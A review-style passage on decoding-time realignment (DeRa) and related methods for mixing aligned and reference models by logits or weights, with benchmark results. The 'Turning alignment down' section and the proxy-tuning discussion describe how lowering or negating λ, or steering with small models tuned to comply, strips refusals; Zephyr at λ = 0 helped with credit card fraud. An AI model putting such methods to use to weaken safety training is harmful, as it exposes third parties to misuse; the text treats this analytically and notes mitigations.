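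Even for λ below 1, the average PickScore error of 0.00036 is more than half the PickScore range. With the β = 2,000 model as the anchor, simply guessing that the three models with stronger penalties score the same as the anchor gives an average error of about 0.0003, only slightly worse than DeRaDiff's 0.0002. HPS is a better test because it falls steadily as β rises, and DeRaDiff's error on HPS is roughly half that of the same guess.

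Manujith and colleagues report a typical error of 20% of the PickScores' standard deviation, 0.0014. But most of that spread comes from the poor score at β = 500, which is never a target when λ is below 1. Without that score, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, smaller than the typical error.

Using the β = 500 model as the anchor gives stronger evidence. That model showed clear reward hacking, with a PickScore at least 0.0035 below the others. Yet every estimate at λ below 1, from any anchor, was off by at most 0.0011, so DeRaDiff recovered most of the lost quality by mixing the original model back in.

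Comparing the images themselves gives a similar result. Manujith and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them, with lower values for more similar sets. The FID between images from the severely reward-hacked β = 250 model and those from the β = 2,000 model was 72.98, and DeRaDiff reduced it to 50.71. Starting from the β = 500 model, DeRaDiff reduced the FID from 61.61 to 47.13, but starting from the β = 750 model, it reduced it only from 50.04 to 48.43. The paper gives no FID between two sets of images from the β = 2,000 model itself. With 1,000 prompts that figure would be well above zero, so it is unclear how much of the remaining distance reflects a real difference. Manujith and colleagues also warn that individual images can look different even when the scores match.

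Above λ = 1, nearly all of DeRaDiff's error in PickScore on SDXL came from underestimating the less regularized models. With Qwen2.5-7B, DeRa had overestimated the less regularized model, so a developer cannot fix extrapolation by adding a standard correction. Manujith and colleagues suggest that the mixture's variance may stop being valid above 1. But under their assumption of equal variances, it does not change with λ, so the error must come from mixing step by step or from imperfect training.

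Interpolation is safer than extrapolation, which is a reason to do the one training run at a low β and search upward. For SDXL, each training run took about 336 GPU-hours, or a week on two A100s, so training at all six strengths took about 2,000. Using one run plus DeRaDiff instead takes 336, or 672 if the developer then retrains at the chosen strength, plus the compute needed to run two models for every test image.

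## Should alignment strength be set at inference, and what other methods allow it?

Liu and colleagues propose two uses for DeRa. A developer can serve the mixture itself and choose λ for each user, prompt or task, or can use DeRa only to find a promising β and then retrain at that value. *decoding time realignment*, the guide by Liu, Guo and colleagues that accompanies their code, lists the same two uses. Liu does not appear to have given a talk or written an essay on the subject, so these two documents are the evidence for Liu's view. Neither takes a position on the larger risks of AI. The paper's short impact statement places DeRa among techniques that promote safe and harmless responses, and does not discuss what happens when someone turns the alignment down.

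### What a per-user setting costs

Retraining at the chosen β produces one model that runs at normal speed, but every user gets the same alignment strength. A provider who wants an adjustable λ has to keep both the reference model and the aligned model running, but can process requests with different values of λ together, because the two models run the same computation whatever λ is. A compromise would be to train at two or three strengths and let users pick one, which needs less computation per request.

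Speculative decoding might avoid some of the extra time. In this method, one model generates several tokens in a row and the others check the whole block in a single pass. Mitchell and colleagues, who combine models of different sizes, used it to generate text about 2.5 times faster with identical output. In DeRa, the aligned model could generate the tokens and the reference model could check them. This would work best with λ near 1, where the mixture's predictions are close to the aligned model's. Liu and colleagues do not report trying it, and it would not save memory.

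The benefit of setting alignment strength at inference is less certain than the drawbacks. Liu and colleagues never vary λ by user or prompt, and each scored experiment applies one value to the whole test set. Tasks do seem to respond differently to alignment strength, since retraining Zephyr with a stronger penalty greatly improved its mathematics but barely affected its chat score. To use this difference, a system would have to recognize a mathematics question before answering it, and the paper gives no rule for choosing λ.

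### Turning alignment down

Anyone who can raise the alignment strength λ can also lower it, and at λ = 0 Zephyr helped with credit card fraud. However, someone who has both the aligned and unaligned models can already run the unaligned one alone.

This reply covers λ = 0 but not negative values, which push the mixture away from the aligned model. In the earlier example with two tokens, λ = −1 gives logits of (4, −2) and cuts the second token's probability from 11.9% in the reference model to 0.25%. If the second token began a refusal, the mixture would refuse less often than the reference model. Zhu and colleagues found that negative values can work in a harmless setting, a mixture of long and short reasoning, where setting λ below 0 made the model reason for longer and raised its mathematics scores by nearly 4% on average. Still, a person with the weights can also fine-tune the model to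 do almost anything, so DeRa mostly saves them some effort.

The reply fails for a hosted service, because its users do not have the reference model. Letting them set λ to 0 would give them access to it. The provider can prevent this by keeping λ within a narrow range around 1.

### Who should choose the setting?

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) make the most direct case for choosing trade-offs after training. They argue that if engineers fix the trade-offs beforehand, the model ends up aligned with the researchers who designed the study, and that a model aimed at a consensus user represents marginalized groups unfairly. They think choosing afterwards is more transparent and leads to better-informed trade-offs. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues also object to relying on a developer's view of universal, static principles. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's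 GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, and conclude that chatbots need a flexible alignment control. But many people enjoy flattery, and some would use such a control to get more of it.

Letting users choose the setting makes sense for tone or length, which mostly affect the user, but harmlessness also affects other people. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars. A more helpful answer is also more harmful, and the neighbor has no say in the setting. To show that the trade-off can be adjusted, the researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two in different proportions. GPT-4's ratings of the answers moved smoothly from one extreme to the other.

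A provider could reasonably let users control style while keeping harmlessness fixed. DeRa cannot do this with a single aligned model, because λ scales everything that alignment training changed. A user who lowered λ to get fewer refusals might also get more invented facts. Controlling these properties separately requires a separately trained model for each, as in DeRa's formula for several rewards.

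Data can also determine the setting. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several models and reward models, each with its own weight, and tune the weights on a small number of prompts whose answers they can score reliably. Their system samples several responses from the reference model and uses the weighted scores to choose among them. A reward model that tends to favor wrong answers can receive a negative weight. They report less reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics. Most conversation, though, has no reliable score to tune against, so someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer.

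### Other ways of combining models

Some related methods combine logits, as DeRa does, and others combine weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The choice affects how many computing resources a method needs and whether two users can have different settings.

| Method | What it combines | What runs for each token | Different strengths for different requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRa | Logits of the reference and aligned models | Two full models | Yes |
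| Rewarded soups | Weights of models trained on different rewards | One model | Only with a separate copy for each setting |
| ExPO | Weights of the SFT and aligned models, extrapolated | One model | Only with a separate copy for each setting |
| Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning | Logits of a large base model and two small models | One large model and two small ones | Yes |
| TrRa | Logits of the reference and aligned models, during training | One model | Only by training another copy |
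| InRa | Logits from two paths through one model | One model, with most layers used twice | Yes |

### Averaging weights

For a rewarded soup, Rame and colleagues train one network on each reward, all from the same starting point, and then take a weighted average of the networks' weights. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average could easily have been useless. It works because fine-tuning from a shared starting point moves the weights only a little. If f gives the logits and Δθ is the change in weights during alignment training, then for small changes

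f(θ_sft + λ · Δθ) ≈ f(θ_sft) + λ · [f(θ_aligned) − f(θ_sft)]

The right-hand side is DeRa's mixture. Weight averaging therefore approximates DeRa, which itself approximates retraining.

Rame and colleagues tested their soups on summarization with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the soups with models trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards. They measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the directly trained models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The results were close, and the soups needed only two training runs.

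Liu and colleagues tried the same idea with DeRa, averaging the weights of Zephyr's SFT and aligned versions. This avoids running a second model, but the averaged models scored lower on MT-Bench than the logit mixtures. The paper shows these scores only as curves. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for mixing predictions in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. When they weighted three objectives equally, mixing predictions gave 12.8% more overall reward than merging parameters.

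### Extrapolating past the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced ExPO, which continues in the direction that alignment training moved the weights:

θ_new = θ_aligned + α · (θ_aligned − θ_sft)

This is weight averaging with λ = 1 + α. They applied it to twelve open models with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and chose α using a reward model that had played no part in training them. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 gained the most after length correction, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. MT-Bench scores rose by as much as 0.66, but seven of the twelve models gained less than 0.1. Zephyr-7b-beta gained only 0.04, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that its MT-Bench score was already near its maximum at λ = 1.

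Zheng and colleagues then trained the same SFT model with DPO on different amounts of preference data. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Share of the data | DPO | DPO with ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

With a fifth of the data, ExPO beat full DPO training by 4 points. At 40%, the gain was much smaller. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to write long answers, since preferred answers in the data tended to be longer. Even a small α made its answers much longer without steadily improving them. Extrapolation amplifies flaws learned in training as well as improvements. The table has only one model per row, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

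The choice of starting model matters too. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the base version of Mistral 7B through its instruction-tuned version, the reward fell. They think this happened because instruction tuning does not itself optimize for human preferences. This is a problem for a suggestion by Liu and colleagues to use DeRa with the public base and instruction-tuned versions of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The experiment extrapolated weights rather than logits, but the explanation would apply to both. An SFT model is a better reference, but the developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen had not released theirs.

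Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2026, extrapolate logits between two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run:

logits = earlier logits + α · (later logits − earlier logits)

This is DeRa's formula with α in place of λ, but the justification is different. Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and found that, for most tokens, the log probability changes almost linearly with the number of training steps. Setting α = 2 should therefore predict the log probabilities after twice as many steps from the earlier checkpoint. In DeRa's derivation, setting λ = 2 halves the KL penalty.

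The difference may help explain why DeRa at λ = 2 scored so far above the retrained Qwen2.5-7B model. Extrapolating from a run that stopped early may be closer to training for longer than to weakening the penalty. That model was trained with DPO, though, which Wang and colleagues did not study.

Their extrapolated model scored 0.4458 on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, compared with 0.4193 for ordinary training. The average over four benchmarks rose from 0.4479 to 0.4667. The coding score rose from 0.179 to 0.198, but in another experiment ordinary training had reached 0.271 on the same benchmark after only 200 steps. The coding gain may therefore only recover part of what was lost later in training.

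They also extrapolated weights, and the AIME24 score rose and then fell as they extrapolated further. The best prediction from steps 0 and 300 was for about step 900, equivalent to λ = 3.

### Transferring fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

DeRa's logits can be written as the reference logits plus λ times the difference between the aligned and reference logits. In emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues take this difference from two small models and add it to a large base model:

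softmax[large base logits + (small tuned logits − small base logits)]

In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small models' probabilities. That ratio represents the implicit reward from small-scale fine-tuning, so the result approximates a large model fine-tuned on the same reward.

One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose the large base model gives "1955" 60%, "Paris" 35% and "Beijing" 5%. It knows the right city but does not reliably answer the question. The small base model gives the same three tokens 60%, 20% and 20%, and after fine-tuning it gives them 2%, 49% and 49%. The small model has learned to answer with a place, although it does not know which. Fine-tuning multiplied the probability of each city by 2.45 and that of the year by 1/30. Applied to the large model,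 these ratios give "Paris" 86%, "Beijing" 12% and "1955" 2%. (The percentages are invented.)

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Alisa Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula, which they call proxy-tuning, and test it on standard benchmarks. They steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. The table gives the win rate on open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), accuracy on GSM8K, and the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

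| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 81.3 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 53.9 |
| 70B base, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 79.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the large base and chat models, averaged over five measures. That is only about 12 percentage points more than the 7B chat model alone, which closes about 76% by the same calculation. The large model helps more with mathematics, where proxy-tuning closes about half of the gap and the 7B chat model about a third.

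Alisa Liu and colleagues also multiplied the difference between the small models by an adjustable factor, which plays the role of λ. Raising the factor from 0.2 to 2 made answers to TruthfulQA steadily more truthful, but the answers were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning made the model decline more questions. A user could reasonably prefer a low factor for informativeness or a high one for truthfulness.

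Proxy-tuning requires access only to the large model's output probabilities, not its weights. Alisa Liu and colleagues used it to update GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, with small models trained on recent news, raising its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%. They encourage companies to share output probabilities so that customers can adapt closed models. But customers could also use small models tuned to comply with harmful requests, so a company that shares full probabilities gives up some control over its model's behavior.

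The models normally need to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, steered by a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, consistently outperformed both its base version and the small tuned model.

### Putting the mixture into one model

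Zhu and colleagues developed two methods that build directly on DeRa. One, training-time realignment (TrRa), computes DeRa's mixture at a chosen λ and trains the reference model to imitate the mixture's next-token probabilities. This produces a single model that runs at normal speed. Because it learns to imitate the mixture rather than a retrained model, it can inherit DeRa's errors.

The test of TrRa used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the reference and DeepScaleR, a version further trained on mathematics, as the aligned model. Training DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU-hours, while TrRa took 200 steps of 16 examples each. At λ = 1.5, the new model scored 41.25% on AIME24, compared with 37.50% for DeepScaleR and 30.00% for the reference. The gain over DeepScaleR amounts to nine more correct answers out of 240, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems. The new model led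 DeepScaleR by less than half a point on the 2025 problems, and the two tied on a third benchmark.

The effect on length is clearer. DeepScaleR averaged 8,520 tokens per AIME24 answer, while the new models averaged 8,091 at λ = 1.5 and 6,004 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, accuracy fell to 29.58%, slightly below the reference.

Inference-time realignment (InRa) keeps λ adjustable. Zhu and colleagues copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers and set some of its weights to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this added layer. To generate text, the system runs the input both with and without the added layer and mixes the resulting logits as in DeRa. For Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer has 222 million parameters, about 3% of the model's size. But both runs use all the original layers, so the key-value cache, which stores intermediate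 results for earlier tokens, doubles in size and generation slows.

At λ = 1, InRa scored about as well as full DPO training on the chat benchmarks. At λ = 2, it scored 50.3 on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 58.0 for DeRa. Its score on the second turn of MT-Bench conversations also fell from 7.53 to 5.58 as λ rose from 0.5 to 2. Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But they trained DeRa's aligned model on the same data, and DeRa scored 8.28 on the second turn at λ = 2, so the added layer is probably part of the problem.
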